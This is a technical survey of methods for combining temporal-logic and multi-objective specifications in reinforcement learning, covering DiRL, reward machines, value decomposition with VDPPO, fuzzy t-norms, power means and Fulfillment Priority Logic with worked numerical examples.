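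In DiRL's main example, an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a building with nine rooms. It has to reach the top-left or the bottom-right room, then the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle. The graph therefore has two paths. DiRL trains a policy for an edge, estimates the policy's probability of success $P$ and gives the edge a weight of $-\log P$. Since the logarithm turns products into sums, the path with the lowest total weight has the highest product of success probabilities.

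Suppose the agent reaches the top-left room with probability 0.9 and the bottom-right room with probability 0.95, giving edge weights of 0.11 and 0.05. DiRL uses Dijkstra's algorithm, which always extends the path with the lowest total weight, so it first trains a policy to go from the bottom-right room to the top-right room. No direct route connects them, so the policy fails and its edge gets a very high weight. DiRL then trains a policy to reach the top-right room from the top-left room. If this policy succeeds with probability 0.8, the path has a total weight of 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33, or a success probability of 0.72.

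DiRL trains each policy only when the search needs it, starting from the states in which the previous policies actually finish. This avoids training on irrelevant edges or from unrealistic starting positions. The product of the success probabilities along the chosen path is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the specification, because the agent might also succeed by another path. As specifications grew longer in tests with rooms and a simulated robot arm, the training DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion, while the performance of methods based on TLTL, the original SPECTRL and reward machines fell quickly. However, composition is not zero-shot, because the agent has to train new policies for the edges of each new graph. Parts of the method also require a simulator that can restart from any state the agent has visited.

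### Reward machines and Skill Machines

Reward machines, which Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, add memory to the reward function. A reward machine is a finite automaton: it has a limited number of states and moves between them when certain events happen. For "get coffee, then go to the office", it needs three states: no coffee, coffee and done. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 in the coffee state but nothing in the no-coffee state.

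Such a reward depends on the past, but it becomes Markov if the agent sees the automaton's state alongside the environment's. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) formally describe this product construction in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. Each state of the product is a pair $(s,u)$ of an environment state and an automaton state, and an ordinary algorithm can learn to act on these pairs.

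When a formula joins objectives with AND, the number of states in its automaton can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. If the task is to visit three places in any order, the automaton needs a state for each combination of places already visited, or $2^3 = 8$ states. With ten places, it needs 1,024. Researchers can generate reward machines automatically from temporal formulas, but Jothimurugan and colleagues note that these machines give sparse rewards.

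Skill Machines, which Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues built on the Boolean task algebra, attach a skill to each automaton state. The agent first learns how to reach each kind of goal. Given a new formula, it plans over the automaton to choose the next transition. That transition is labelled with a Boolean expression, such as "coffee and no broken decorations", and the agent composes a skill for it from its stored values. When the expression is satisfied, the automaton changes state and the agent switches to the next skill.

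The agent can follow a new formula without further training, but its route may be longer than necessary. Suppose one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 20 steps from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 6 steps from the office. The best skill for "get coffee" goes to the nearer machine, so the whole trip to the office takes 23 steps, although it would take 11 using the other machine. Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues therefore also use the composed policy as a starting point for further learning.

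### Why discounted rewards can't express "eventually"

Translating a formula into a reward is safe only if every policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation into discounted rewards guarantees this, even for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal".

Suppose an agent has two actions. The first takes it straight to the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. The second takes it to a waiting room, from which it moves to the goal with probability 0.01 at each step. The second action is better because it is certain to succeed eventually. But if the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and the discount factor is 0.99, the first action is worth 0.89 and the second only 0.49.

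Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 fixes this case, since the second action is then worth 0.99 and the first 0.90. But if the chance of leaving the waiting room is only 0.00001 per step, the second action's value drops to 0.09. The designer has to choose the reward before knowing these probabilities, so for any choice there is some environment in which the agent prefers the wrong action.

The proof extends this reasoning to every discounted reward machine, and even to rewards that depend on the entire past. In a deterministic environment, reaching the goal at once must earn more than never reaching it, by some margin. Because of discounting, rewards after a certain number of steps add almost nothing to the total. A route that nearly always takes longer than that must therefore earn almost the same as never arriving, even though it is certain to succeed.

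Averaging rewards over an infinite run solves the problem for this formula. If a machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the agent reaches the goal and 0 before, the long-run average is 1 for a successful run and 0 for any other. The expected average therefore equals the probability of reaching the goal, however long that takes.

But averages fail for "always eventually", which requires an event to happen again and again. If the event happens once in a million steps, the formula holds, but the average is almost the same as if the event never happened. The agent may then prefer a gamble with a 99% chance that the event happens at every step and a 1% chance that it never happens, over a policy that is certain to satisfy the formula but rarely produces the event. Alur and colleagues prove that no single machine that reads only the labels of events can avoid this problem in all environments.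 Their proof doesn't exclude machines built for a particular set of states.

### Why finite experience may not be enough

One could instead try to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula directly, without translating it into rewards, but Yang and colleagues show that a standard learning guarantee is then available only for some formulas. The guarantee, called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is that with high probability the agent finds a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that it can bound in advance. They prove that this is possible for an LTL formula if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. This condition holds for "safe for the next two steps" but not for "eventually" or "always".

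Their argument uses two environments that look identical at first. In both, the agent starts in a state with two actions, and either action almost always leaves it there. With a small probability $p$, one action leads to the goal and the other to a trap. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal.

The agent can only guess which action is right until it first leaves the starting state. The chance of leaving within $N$ attempts is at most $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about 0.1% for a million attempts when $p$ is one in a billion. For any number of attempts, a small enough $p$ makes them almost useless, even though the right action is certain to succeed in the long run and the wrong one always fails.

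Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future, which is also why they distort the objective. If $p$ is tiny, the goal is so far in the future that choosing the wrong action barely lowers the discounted return. In an unrestricted environment, a designer can therefore have a guarantee for a discounted objective or an exact statement of "eventually", but not both.

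The result is less restrictive in practice because most real tasks have a deadline. "Reach the goal within 1,000 steps" can be checked after 1,000 steps, so a guarantee exists. Yang and colleagues also list methods that get guarantees by making assumptions about the environment. For example, an agent that knows a lower limit on $p$ can work out how long to keep trying.

### When optimal values break the logic

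Both counterexamples depend on events with unknown probabilities. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026) study deterministic systems, which have no such events. They keep robustness as the objective instead of replacing it with a sum of rewards, and ask how the optimal value for a formula depends on those for simpler formulas. The optimal value $V^*[p](x)$ is the highest robustness for formula $p$ that any sequence of actions can achieve from state $x$.

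For a fixed trajectory, the robustness of an AND is exactly the minimum of the separate scores. For optimal values, Sharpless and colleagues prove only an inequality:

$$V^*[p \land q](x) \le \min\{V^*[p](x),\, V^*[q](x)\}$$

Their example is a person who wants to canoe across a river without hitting a rock, at a place where every route across hits one. Suppose staying on the bank scores −5 for crossing and 1 for avoiding rocks, while paddling across scores 1 for crossing and −1 for avoiding rocks. Each objective has an optimal value of 1, so the minimum of the two optimal values is 1. But staying scores −5 for both objectives together and paddling scores −1, so the optimal value for both together is −1. The two separate optimal values come from different behaviour, as at the fork in the first section.

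### Rules for decomposing a value

Control engineers already knew how to compute some of these values from a field called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. It provides Bellman equations for "always" and "until" with minima and maxima in place of sums. If $q$ is the safety score, $r$ the target score and $V^+$ the highest value among the possible next states, the equation for "$q$ until $r$" is

$$V = \min\{q,\ \max\{r, V^+\}\}$$

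In words, the agent can count its current target score or continue in the hope of a better one, but the result can't exceed its current safety score. For learning, the researchers use a discounted version:

$$V = (1-\gamma)\min\{r,q\} + \gamma\min\{\max\{r,V^+\},\,q\}$$

Repeatedly applying this version always converges to a single solution, which approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

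Sharpless and colleagues' value decomposition rules reduce more complex formulas to equations like these. They rely on the fact that choosing the best actions means taking a maximum, and the order of two maxima doesn't matter.

- For OR, the optimal value is the larger of the two separate optimal values.
- For "$p$ until $q$", the agent can first solve $q$ and then treat its optimal value in each state as a target score.
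- For "next $p$", the agent can likewise solve $p$ first and then use its optimal value one step later.
- For AND, the optimal value is the minimum of the two separate values if the agent's actions can't affect one of them. A predicate about the current state meets this condition, because the agent can no longer change where it is.

For example, under these rules, an agent given the objective "eventually always safe" first computes how well it can stay safe forever from each state. It then solves an ordinary reachability problem whose target is the set of states where that value is good.

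An AND of two future goals doesn't fit any of the rules directly, so Sharpless and colleagues first rewrite the formula. To visit both A and B, the agent must reach one of them first and still be able to reach the other. "Eventually A and eventually B" therefore becomes

$$\text{eventually } \big[(A \text{ and eventually } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and eventually } A)\big]$$

Each inner AND now joins a predicate about the current state with a future goal, so the fourth rule applies. The rewriting uses no negation, so it preserves the formula's robustness scores as well as its truth.

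Suppose A lies behind a one-way door, and success scores 1 and failure −1. The robot can reach either place from the start, so each has an optimal value of 1. But it can't get from A to B, so A as a first destination scores the minimum of 1 and −1, which is −1. B as a first destination scores 1 because the robot can go on to A. The robot therefore learns to visit B first, although the original formula doesn't specify an order.

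Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had already solved problems with two objectives in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*. The new theorem covers any number $N$ of "until" formulas joined with AND, along with a permanent safety rule. Each step removes one objective until none are left. This takes $2^N - 1$ reach-avoid values, one for each non-empty set of remaining objectives. Ten targets need 1,023 values, far fewer than the 3,628,800 orders in which the agent could visit them. The permanent safety rule adds one more value. If the formula fixes the order, $N$ reach-avoid values are enough.

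### Goals that recur forever

"Always eventually" is harder because a delivery robot that visits its target then faces the same task again. The optimal value therefore appears on both sides of its own equation, which may have many solutions. For example, if the robot can stay on its only target forever, with target and safety scores of 1, the equation becomes $V = \min\{1, V\}$. Both −7 and the correct answer, 1, satisfy it.

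Sharpless and colleagues solve this with a new equation for a loop of targets. If $q$ is now the lowest of all the safety scores, the value of pursuing target $i$ satisfies

$$V_i = (1-\gamma)\min\{r_i,q\} + \gamma\min\Big\{\max\big\{\min\{r_i, V_{i+1}^+\},\ V_i^+\big\},\ q\Big\}$$

At the inner maximum, the robot can either accept its current score for target $i$ and move on to target $i+1$, or keep pursuing target $i$. After the last target, the loop returns to the first. For the robot on its target, the equation becomes $V = (1-\gamma) + \gamma V$ for any $V$ up to 1, and its only solution is 1. The researchers prove that the equation always has a unique solution, which approaches the true value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In that limit, the order of the targets doesn't matter because the robot visits all of them forever. With $\gamma$ below 1, the equation favours shorter loops.

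### Simulations and robot experiments

Sharpless and colleagues wrote a program that converts a formula into a graph of values, and an algorithm, VDPPO, that learns all the values together. VDPPO is a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It uses one small neural network for all the values and another for all the policies, with an extra input that identifies the current subtask. In an ablation, they found that sharing networks performed about as well as training separate ones and was nearly $N$ times faster for $N$ subtasks.

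During a run, the agent starts with the policy for the whole formula and switches to the policy for the remaining subtasks whenever it satisfies one. Switching immediately is enough to satisfy the formula but may not maximize robustness. If a robot enters a target region with a score of 0.1 and could reach 0.5 by going further in, it may do better to switch later. A follow-up, *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026), extends value functions to histories of states to determine when the agent should switch.

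The simulations compared VDPPO with four other methods:

- PPO with the robustness score as its reward.
- PPO with a network that has memory.
- LCRL, which adds an automaton's state to the agent's own.
- TL-MPPI, which samples many possible trajectories and improves the ones with the best robustness.

The researchers trained each method with three random seeds and tested it from 256 starting positions. In a simple environment with a single moving agent, every method did worse as the number of targets grew, but VDPPO consistently did best. When the formula fixed the order of the targets, VDPPO reliably handled up to 128 of them. The February 2026 preprint compared VDPPO only with LCRL and TL-MPPI, and neither succeeded more than 40% of the time with five targets in a fixed order. This is probably because an agent that explores at random rarely completes a long sequence, so it gets little useful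 feedback on the full task.

VDPPO also had the highest success rate by a wide margin in three harder simulations: herding, delivery and moving objects with a robot arm. These results are good evidence that decomposition works better than learning the whole task at once. They don't show that exact decomposition is better than other ways to divide a task, because the baselines didn't include DiRL or Skill Machines. TL-MPPI was also at a disadvantage in herding because it followed a trajectory planned in advance, while the simulated sheep moved in response to the herders.

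In the first hardware experiment, a small drone and a four-legged robot herded three "sheep" drones through a narrow gap. The herding drone flew through the gap to gather the sheep while the slower robot waited where they would come out. The robot moved aside as they came through and then kept them from spreading out. In the second experiment, two drones repeatedly visited changing delivery targets and returned to the four-legged robot for supplies. The robot had to stay in a central area where the drones were not allowed to fly, so it moved along the edge to meet them. The researchers report successful runs but no success rates for the hardware, so the experiments show that the method can work on real robots but not how reliably.

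### Limits of the decomposition

The number of values still doubles with each extra target that the agent can visit in any order, so 20 targets would need over a million. Automata grow in the same way. Sharpless and colleagues suggest computing only part of the graph, but leave this to future work.

Their rules also depend on the system being deterministic. If outcomes are random, the agent maximizes an expected score, and the equalities become inequalities because expectations don't preserve maxima and minima. OR fails for the same reason as in Van Niekerk and colleagues' example with purple and blue states. Sharpless and colleagues point out that the training method can still work in practice with random outcomes, but is no longer exact. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) instead studies systems with an adversary and applies the theory to drug dosing.

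Maximizing robustness can also cause unintended behaviour. After reaching its target, a robot may move far from an obstacle just to increase its safety margin. Designers can reduce this by rescaling a predicate or giving it only two values. Sharpless and colleagues mostly used two-valued predicates in their experiments, so their results mainly show that VDPPO can satisfy formulas and provide less evidence about whether the size of the robustness score is useful.

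### Where meaning can be lost before composition

All of these methods require information about which predicates are true. Alur and colleagues assume that a simulator provides this for every state, and Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the agent can evaluate every predicate wherever it is. In the hardware experiments, a tracking system reported each robot's position, so it was easy to check whether a drone had reached its target, but a robot that has to recognize a "residential area" from camera images will make mistakes.

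Temporal operators such as "eventually" and "always" can magnify these mistakes because they take a maximum or minimum over steps, so a single error can change the result. Suppose a detector wrongly reports "at the goal" in 1% of steps, independently each time. Over 100 steps, there is a 63% chance of at least one false report, which is enough to satisfy "eventually at the goal" even if the robot never got there. The same error rate in a wall detector would make a safe trajectory fail "always safe" 63% of the time. An average over the steps would change by only about 1 percentage point. Training can make false reports more frequent, because an agent rewarded for the detector's reports can learn to seek out states that cause them.

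The formula may also differ from what the designer wants. For example, "safe until at the goal" permits a crash immediately after the agent reaches the goal. Making a formula more detailed can help the agent learn, but it also changes the task. In the herding experiment, the aim was to bring the herd to a target and keep it there without collisions. The formula also required the herd to gather in front of the gap and then pass through it. Any trajectory that satisfies the formula achieves the original aim, but one that reaches the target by another route would not satisfy the formula. This makes little difference if the gap is the only way through, but if there is a better route, exact composition will give the optimal policy for a formula that forbids that route.

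## Objectives met by degrees: fuzzy logic, power means and Fulfillment Priority Logic

Robustness scores depend on the units of their predicates, so a designer can't easily compare a margin of 0.2 metres with one of 0.2 volts. One remedy is to score every objective from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. Fuzzy logic, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965, extends AND, OR and NOT to such scores. NOT usually turns a score $a$ into $1-a$. AND can be defined in many ways, none of which has every property a designer might want.

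### T-norms

Fuzzy logicians usually require AND to be a t-norm (short for triangular norm). A t-norm is a function $T(a,b)$ of two scores that is commutative, associative and monotone and has 1 as its identity element, so that $T(a,1)=a$. Each t-norm has a matching OR, $1-T(1-a,1-b)$, which follows from De Morgan's laws. If both scores are 0 or 1, every t-norm agrees with the ordinary AND. They differ on the scores in between:

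| T-norm | Formula | 0.8 AND 0.6 | 0.5 AND 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | $\min(a,b)$ | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product | $ab$ | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Łukasiewicz | $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ | 0.4 | 0 |

The product makes sense for probabilities. If two independent events have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both happen with probability 0.48. The product makes less sense for degrees of success, because two objectives that are each half met give a combined score of only a quarter.

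The minimum is the only idempotent t-norm, and the proof takes one line. Suppose $T(a,a)=a$ for every score, and take any $a \le b$. Then

$$a = T(a,a) \le T(a,b) \le T(a,1) = a$$

The first step uses idempotence, the two inequalities use monotonicity and the last step uses the identity law. Therefore $T(a,b)=a$, which is the smaller score. Commutativity covers the case where $b$ is smaller.

The proof does not use associativity, so giving up associativity alone does not allow an idempotent AND other than the minimum. A designer who wants one must give up monotonicity or the identity law.

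### Progress that the minimum hides

As with robustness, taking the minimum can hide partial progress and slow learning. If a car scores 0.3 for both safety and speed, raising the speed score to 0.6 leaves the minimum at 0.3, while the product rises from 0.09 to 0.18.

Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call this the shadowing problem. They study signal temporal logic (STL), a temporal logic for continuous signals, and they use robustness scores, which are negative when an objective fails. They list six properties that they want from AND:

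- **Soundness:** the combined score is nonnegative exactly when every objective holds.
- **Idempotence and commutativity:** equal scores combine to the same score, and order doesn't matter.
- **Weak smoothness:** the combined score never jumps, and its slopes change continuously except where two objectives tie for the lowest score.
- **Shadow-lifting:** if all objectives have the same nonzero score, raising any one of them raises the combined score.
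- **Boundedness:** the combined score lies between the lowest and the highest score.
- **Scale invariance:** multiplying all scores by a positive number multiplies the combined score by the same number.

The minimum has all of these properties except shadow-lifting. It meets Varnai and Dimarogonas's definition of weak smoothness because its slopes change only where two objectives tie for the lowest score, although they mark it as failing. They leave associativity off the list because it conflicts with shadow-lifting. An associative and idempotent AND would give (1, 1, 1.1) and (1, 1.1, 1.1) the same result, since both reduce to (1, 1.1), although the second set of scores is better.

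They also prove that no AND can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere, so they require only weak smoothness. Suppose one objective scores exactly 0 and the other is positive. Lowering the first slightly makes the combined score negative, so by continuity the combined score must be 0, however high the second objective scores. The combined score is therefore flat along both axes at (0, 0). If it were smooth there, it would also be flat along the diagonal, but idempotence requires it to rise along the diagonal with a slope of 1.

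Another conflict involves monotonicity. Suppose both objectives start at −1 and only the second rises. The combined score also starts at −1, and shadow-lifting makes it rise at first. But Varnai and Dimarogonas show that soundness, weak smoothness, boundedness and scale invariance together force it back towards −1 as the second score grows without limit. So at some point, improving the second objective must lower the combined score. This is the same argument as the one-line proof about t-norms, with an infinitely high score in place of 1.

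Their main theorem is that an AND with all six properties does exist. Write $m$ for the lowest score and $d_i = (\rho_i - m)/m$ for the relative distance of score $\rho_i$ from it. Their operator is

$$A(\rho_1,\dots,\rho_M) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_i m\,e^{d_i}\,e^{\nu d_i}}{\sum_i e^{\nu d_i}} & \text{if } m<0\\[2ex] \dfrac{\sum_i \rho_i\,e^{-\nu d_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\nu d_i}} & \text{if } m>0\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } m=0\end{cases}$$

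Both fractions are weighted averages that give the most weight to the lowest score. The top line also replaces each score with a negative number, so that a well-met objective can't make up for a failed one. A higher $\nu$ brings the operator closer to the minimum.

With $\nu = 3$, the value in their experiment, scores of −1 and −1 combine to −1, −1 and −0.6 combine to −0.924, and −1 and 1 combine to −0.998. An agent whose first objective is stuck at −1 can therefore raise its combined score by letting a second objective that it had already met fall from 1 to −0.6.

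Varnai and Dimarogonas tested the operator on a simulated robot that had to keep returning to two nearby regions. They compared it with the minimum and with an earlier operator based on arithmetic and geometric means, with 25 runs per setting. Among successful runs, the new operator satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum. When a controller guided the robot towards the right solution, both the new operator and the minimum succeeded in every run. Without that guidance, the minimum succeeded in 84% of runs, the new operator in 60% and the earlier operator in 48%. The new operator's more informative score therefore sped up learning but also left more runs stuck than the minimum did. The experiment covers only one simple task, and Varnai and Dimarogonas call the results preliminary.

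### Power means

Another way to make every improvement count is to keep monotonicity and give up the identity law. Power means do this. For nonnegative scores $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the power mean with parameter $p$ is

$$\mu_p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The formula is undefined at $p=0$, but its limit there is the geometric mean, $(x_1x_2\cdots x_n)^{1/n}$. Raising $p$ moves the result from the lowest score towards the highest, as the table shows for the scores 0.25 and 1. The last two columns give the slopes, which are the rates at which the combined score changes with each individual score.

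| $p$ | Name | Mean of 0.25 and 1 | Slope for the 0.25 | Slope for the 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\infty$ | Minimum | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| −2 | | 0.34 | 1.29 | 0.02 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.08 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Root mean square | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| $\infty$ | Maximum | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If $p$ is finite and all scores are positive, improving any objective raises the mean. When $p<1$, the mean is most sensitive to the lowest score, so an agent that follows the gradient will mostly work on that objective. The arithmetic mean ($p=1$) is equally sensitive to every score, however far apart they are.

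For $p \le 0$, a single score of 0 makes the mean 0, as one would expect of AND. But this brings back the shadowing problem in its worst form, because while one objective scores exactly 0, progress on the others does not change the mean.

### Which Boolean laws survive

Like the ordinary average, the other power means between the minimum and the maximum are not associative. Take the geometric mean of 0.25, 1 and 1, two at a time:

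- Combining 0.25 with 1 gives 0.5, and combining that with the other 1 gives 0.71.
- Combining the two 1s gives 1, and combining that with 0.25 gives 0.5.

Taking the mean of all three at once gives 0.63. The low score has a weight of a quarter in the first case, a half in the second and a third in the last.

The next table compares the geometric mean with the three t-norms. Each operation serves as AND, with $1-a$ as NOT and OR derived from the two by De Morgan's laws.

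| Law | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Commutativity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Associativity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Absorption | Yes | No | No | No |
| Distributivity | Yes | No | No | No |
| Identity elements | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complements | No | No | Yes | No |
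| Every improvement counts | No | Yes, if no score is 0 | No | Yes, if no score is 0 |

Most of these laws fail for the geometric mean. Combining a score with 1 under AND should leave it unchanged, but 0.25 AND 1 gives 0.5. Absorption fails too. If safety scores 0.25 and speed scores 1, then "safe or fast" scores 1, so "safe, and also safe or fast" scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Distributivity also fails. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ score 0.25, 1 and 0, then $a \land (b \lor c)$ scores 0.5, but $(a \land b) \lor (a \land c)$ scores 0.29. The same laws fail for every finite $p \le 0$, but they all hold if the scores can only be 0 or 1.

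Without associativity, idempotence gives only limited protection against double counting. An objective combined only with itself keeps its score, but repeating it inside a larger formula can change the result. With $a=0.25$ and $b=1$, the geometric mean gives $a \land b$ a score of 0.5 and $a \land (a \land b)$ a score of 0.35. A designer would therefore still count crash damage twice by listing both collisions and repair costs, as in Knox and colleagues' warning about driving rewards.

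### Fulfillment Priority Logic

El Mabsout and colleagues turn power means into a small language called Fulfillment Priority Logic (FPL). The designer first writes each objective as a reward between 0 and 1. If an agent earned the full reward of 1 at every step, its discounted total would be $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the usual action values by $1-\gamma$ therefore brings them back to the range from 0 to 1:

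$$FQ_i^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,Q_i^\pi(s,a)$$

The result is a fulfillment Q-value, which is a discounted average over time of how well policy $\pi$ is expected to meet objective $i$. FPL combines these values with four operations. Here $u$ is the score of a formula:

| Operation | Score |
|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | $\mu_p(u_A, u_B)$, with $p \le 0$ |
| NOT $A$ | $1 - u_A$ |
| $A$ OR $B$ | $1 - \mu_p(1-u_A,\,1-u_B)$, with $p \le 0$ |
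| $A$ with offset $\delta$ | $\dfrac{u_A + \max(\delta,0)}{1+\delta}$ |

The limit on $p$ ensures that AND is 0 whenever one of its objectives scores 0. With a positive $p$, one complete success and one complete failure would combine to a positive score.

El Mabsout and colleagues illustrate the operators with two competing objectives. The agent chooses efforts $b_0$ and $b_1$ between 0 and 1, and each effort undermines the other objective:

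$$f_0 = b_0(1-\alpha b_1), \qquad f_1 = b_1(1-\alpha b_0)$$

With full competition, $\alpha=1$, the geometric mean is highest when both efforts are 0.5 and both objectives score 0.25. The arithmetic mean is 0.25 at that point but 0.5 when one objective scores 1 and the other 0. El Mabsout and colleagues conclude that under competition a weighted sum acts more like OR than like a compromise. In this example, that is true only if competition is strong. When $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the arithmetic mean is also highest when the agent puts full effort into both objectives.

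FPL combines the values of different objectives under the policy that the agent is currently training, so it avoids the mistake of adding or comparing optimal values that come from different policies. But each new formula requires new training, so FPL can't compose existing solutions zero-shot.

### Priority offsets

An offset lowers an objective's priority. With $\delta=0.5$, a score of 0 becomes 0.33 and a score of 1 stays at 1. The adjusted score is never very low, so an agent maximizing the AND of the objectives improves the others first.

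For the geometric mean, we can calculate exactly when the priority changes. If speed $f_0$ has offset $\delta$ and safety $f_1$ has none, the combined score is proportional to $\sqrt{(f_0+\delta)f_1}$. A small gain in safety raises this score more than an equal gain in speed as long as $f_1 < f_0 + \delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a speed of 0, safety has priority until it reaches 0.5.

El Mabsout and colleagues describe this as a form of lexicographic ordering, which means strict priority, but the agent still trades one objective against the other. If safety is at 0.1 and speed at 0, the agent would give up 0.01 in safety, a tenth of an already very low score, to gain 0.1 in speed, because $0.6 \times 0.09$ is more than $0.5 \times 0.1$.

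The language also permits negative offsets, down to −1, which should raise an objective's priority, but the formula doesn't work for them. With $\delta=-0.5$, the denominator is 0.5, so a score of 0.8 becomes 1.6, which is outside the permitted range. A score of 0.3 becomes 0.6, which overstates how well the objective is met and, for $p<0$, lowers its priority instead of raising it. At $\delta=-1$, the formula divides by zero. El Mabsout and colleagues use the same denominator in the preprint and the conference version, so it isn't a misprint in just one of them.

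A likely repair is to divide by $1+|\delta|$. An offset of −0.5 would then turn 0.3 into 0.2 and keep every score between 0 and 1. With a plain geometric mean, this version still wouldn't change the ranking of policies, because multiplying one of the scores by a constant changes all combined scores in the same proportion. The mistake doesn't affect the published experiments, whose offsets are all positive.

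### What a high score guarantees

A designer who sees a combined score of 0.9 will want to know how badly any one objective could be doing. For an AND of $n$ objectives, the worst case is that all the others score 1. Let $y$ be the combined score and $f$ the lowest individual score, and take $p<0$. A number of at most 1 raised to a negative power is at least 1, so

$$n\,y^p = \sum_i f_i^p \ge (n-1) + f^p$$

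Rearranging gives $f^p \le n(y^p-1)+1$. Taking the $p$-th root reverses the inequality because $p$ is negative:

$$f \ge \big(n(y^p-1)+1\big)^{1/p}$$

El Mabsout and colleagues call this the minimum fulfillment bound. For the geometric mean, it becomes $f \ge y^n$.

Their numerical example is wrong and makes the guarantee look much weaker than it is. They write that for two objectives, $p=-2$ and a combined score of 0.9, each objective has a fulfillment of at least 0.38. But $0.9^{-2}$ is 1.235, so the expression in brackets is $2 \times 0.235 + 1 = 1.469$, and raising it to the power $-1/2$ gives a minimum of 0.83. The figure of 0.38 is correct for a combined score of 0.5.

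The table shows the lowest score any objective can have in three cases. It includes the arithmetic mean for comparison, although FPL doesn't allow it as AND.

| Combined score | Objectives | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | $p=-2$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.90 |

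With two objectives and a high score, the choice of mean hardly matters, and even an ordinary average guarantees at least 0.80 on each objective. The negative powers help when scores are lower or there are more objectives. But the guarantee weakens as objectives are added, because the identity law fails. An objective at 0.25 gives a geometric mean of 0.87 if the designer lists nine others that the agent meets perfectly. A designer can therefore raise the score by adding easy objectives, without changing what the agent does.

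Offsets weaken the guarantee further. In the formula for LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad, fuel is one of five objectives and has an offset of 0.5. If the lander fails completely on fuel and meets the other four perfectly, the geometric mean is still 0.80. El Mabsout and colleagues' claim that the conjunction ensures that all objectives must ultimately be satisfied is therefore too strong for an objective with a large offset.

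### Balanced Policy Gradient

The algorithm that trains agents on these formulas is called Balanced Policy Gradient (BPG). It extends DDPG, a standard method with two neural networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their value. BPG makes three changes:

1. The critic estimates a separate fulfillment Q-value for each objective, instead of one value for the total reward.
2. The actor adjusts its actions to increase the score that the FPL formula gives to those estimates. The slopes of the power means determine how much each objective influences the adjustment.
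3. After each episode, the algorithm calculates the fulfillment that the agent actually achieved from each step onwards, and it penalizes the critic for estimates that differ from it.

The third change addresses critics' tendency to overestimate values. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may still choose well if all estimates are too high by a similar amount. In FPL, an error can change the agent's priorities. Suppose safety is really at 0.3 and speed at 0.5, but the critic estimates safety at 0.8. AND will then lead the agent to prioritize speed, although safety is less fulfilled.

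El Mabsout and colleagues tested the correction on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with settings chosen to make the critic less stable. After 38,000 steps, the average error without the correction was 0.627, on a scale where values range from 0 to 1. With it, the error fell to 0.146, or to 0.138 when they gave the correction more weight. Errors of this size also limit how useful the minimum fulfillment bound is in practice, because the bound holds for the true values and the agent and its designer have only the critic's estimates.

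### Faster learning, lower final scores

El Mabsout and colleagues compared BPG with DDPG and three newer algorithms on four standard control tasks, using 10 random seeds. One of the newer algorithms, CrossQ, needs relatively little experience. They trained BPG on FPL formulas but measured every agent by each task's original reward. The table shows how many steps three of the algorithms needed to reach a set reward on two of the tasks.

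| Task | Target reward | BPG | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,000 | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |
| LunarLander | 200 | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |

BPG also learned faster than the other algorithms on the remaining two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching a target with an arm. This is a strong result because BPG didn't train on the reward used in the comparison. But its formulas also contain information that the original rewards don't provide in the same form. In Hopper, for example, the original reward measures only the robot's forward speed, while the formula scores the speed of each limb separately. Part of the advantage may come from these more detailed scores. Comparing BPG with agents trained on a weighted sum of the same scores would show how much.

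An ablation on Hopper removed FPL and kept the rest of BPG. After 48,000 steps, agents with FPL averaged a reward of 2,289, compared with 750 for those without it. They also scored 0.625 on the FPL formula, compared with 0.194.

Many of the agents without FPL had learned to stand still. Hopper's original reward at each step is

$$1 + \text{forward speed} - 0.001 \times \lVert\text{action}\rVert^2$$

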